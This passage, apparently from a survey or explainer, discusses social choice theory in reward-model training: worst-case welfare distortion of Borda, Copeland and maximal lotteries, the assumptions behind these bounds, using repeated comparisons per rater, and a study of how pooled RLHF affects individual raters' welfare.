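According to earlier work by Gölz and colleagues, maximal lotteries halve this figure. The table shows the limits as the share of the best possible welfare that each method guarantees.

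| β | Chance that a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Borda or Copeland | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10% | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent, because a consistent rater chooses the same way whether the preference is weak or strong. If raters are perfectly consistent, the distortion of the Borda count and Copeland's rule has no finite limit in the standard model. The Borda result is encouraging for the usual way of training reward models, which can produce the same ranking as the Borda count. Gölz and colleagues had proved only that its distortion grows no faster than β², the limit that Halpern and colleagues still give in their June 2026 survey. The version by Gölz and colleagues also allows the developer to sample some pairs more often than others, which is closer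 to how developers collect comparisons.

All these figures describe the worst case, and the proofs make strong assumptions: a single prompt, a fixed list of answers, and an unlimited number of raters who are all equally consistent. These limits do not include the separate loss described by Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about trade-offs between prompts. The Borda limit applies to choosing the top answer outright, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues report that the guarantee for Nash learning still holds with such a penalty, if the comparison is with models that stay equally close to the starting model.

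The assumption about welfare is the hardest to check. The proofs place everyone's welfare on a common scale from 0 to 1 and add it up, so they assume that researchers can compare one person's gains with another's. Distortion measures how much welfare is lost when people report only a ranking. It does not measure the errors that arise when people report scores but use the scale differently.

Developers could recover some of the lost information by linking several judgments to the same rater. Suppose A and B each win half of their comparisons. Everyone might be indifferent, or half the raters might strongly prefer A and the other half B. One judgment from each rater can't distinguish these cases. If each rater judged the pair twice, indifferent raters would contradict themselves about half the time and committed ones hardly ever. Halpern and colleagues describe a more general result, that under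 certain conditions two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, while one is not.

### Should social choice still guide training?

Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, should guide the use of diverse human feedback. The strongest reason is that developers can't avoid combining conflicting preferences. Raters disagree, but a reward model gives each answer one score, so the training formula determines how their preferences are combined, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. Dai and Fleisig observe that RLHF researchers have concentrated on predicting preferences for new answers and paid little attention to combining conflicting preferences.

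Supporters of this view can adapt voting theory to reward models without treating training as an election. Dai and Fleisig rewrite the classical conditions to fit reward models. Their version of unanimity covers answers that nobody has judged and people who never served as raters, and it can ignore preferences too small to matter. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects unanimity and majority winners even when the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features. Standard training methods can't use that rule directly because they need a formula that changes smoothly with the scores. An and colleagues offer smooth versions of Copeland's rule and one other voting rule, but have tested them only on artificial data.

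In a more practical example, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their comparisons of chatbot answers, then calculated how different training methods would affect each person. Some people ended up worse off under ordinary pooled training than if the system had chosen between answers at random. The same happened when the researchers maximised total welfare. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person could prevent this, but it lowered average welfare, mostly because of what it took to protect a small number of people.

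To calculate total welfare, the researchers inferred how strongly people felt from how predictably they chose. This is a familiar weakness, because someone who cares deeply but answers erratically would count for little. The rule that nobody should do worse than under random choice is less exposed to this problem, because a developer only has to know whether each person gains or loses, not whether one person's gain is larger than another's.
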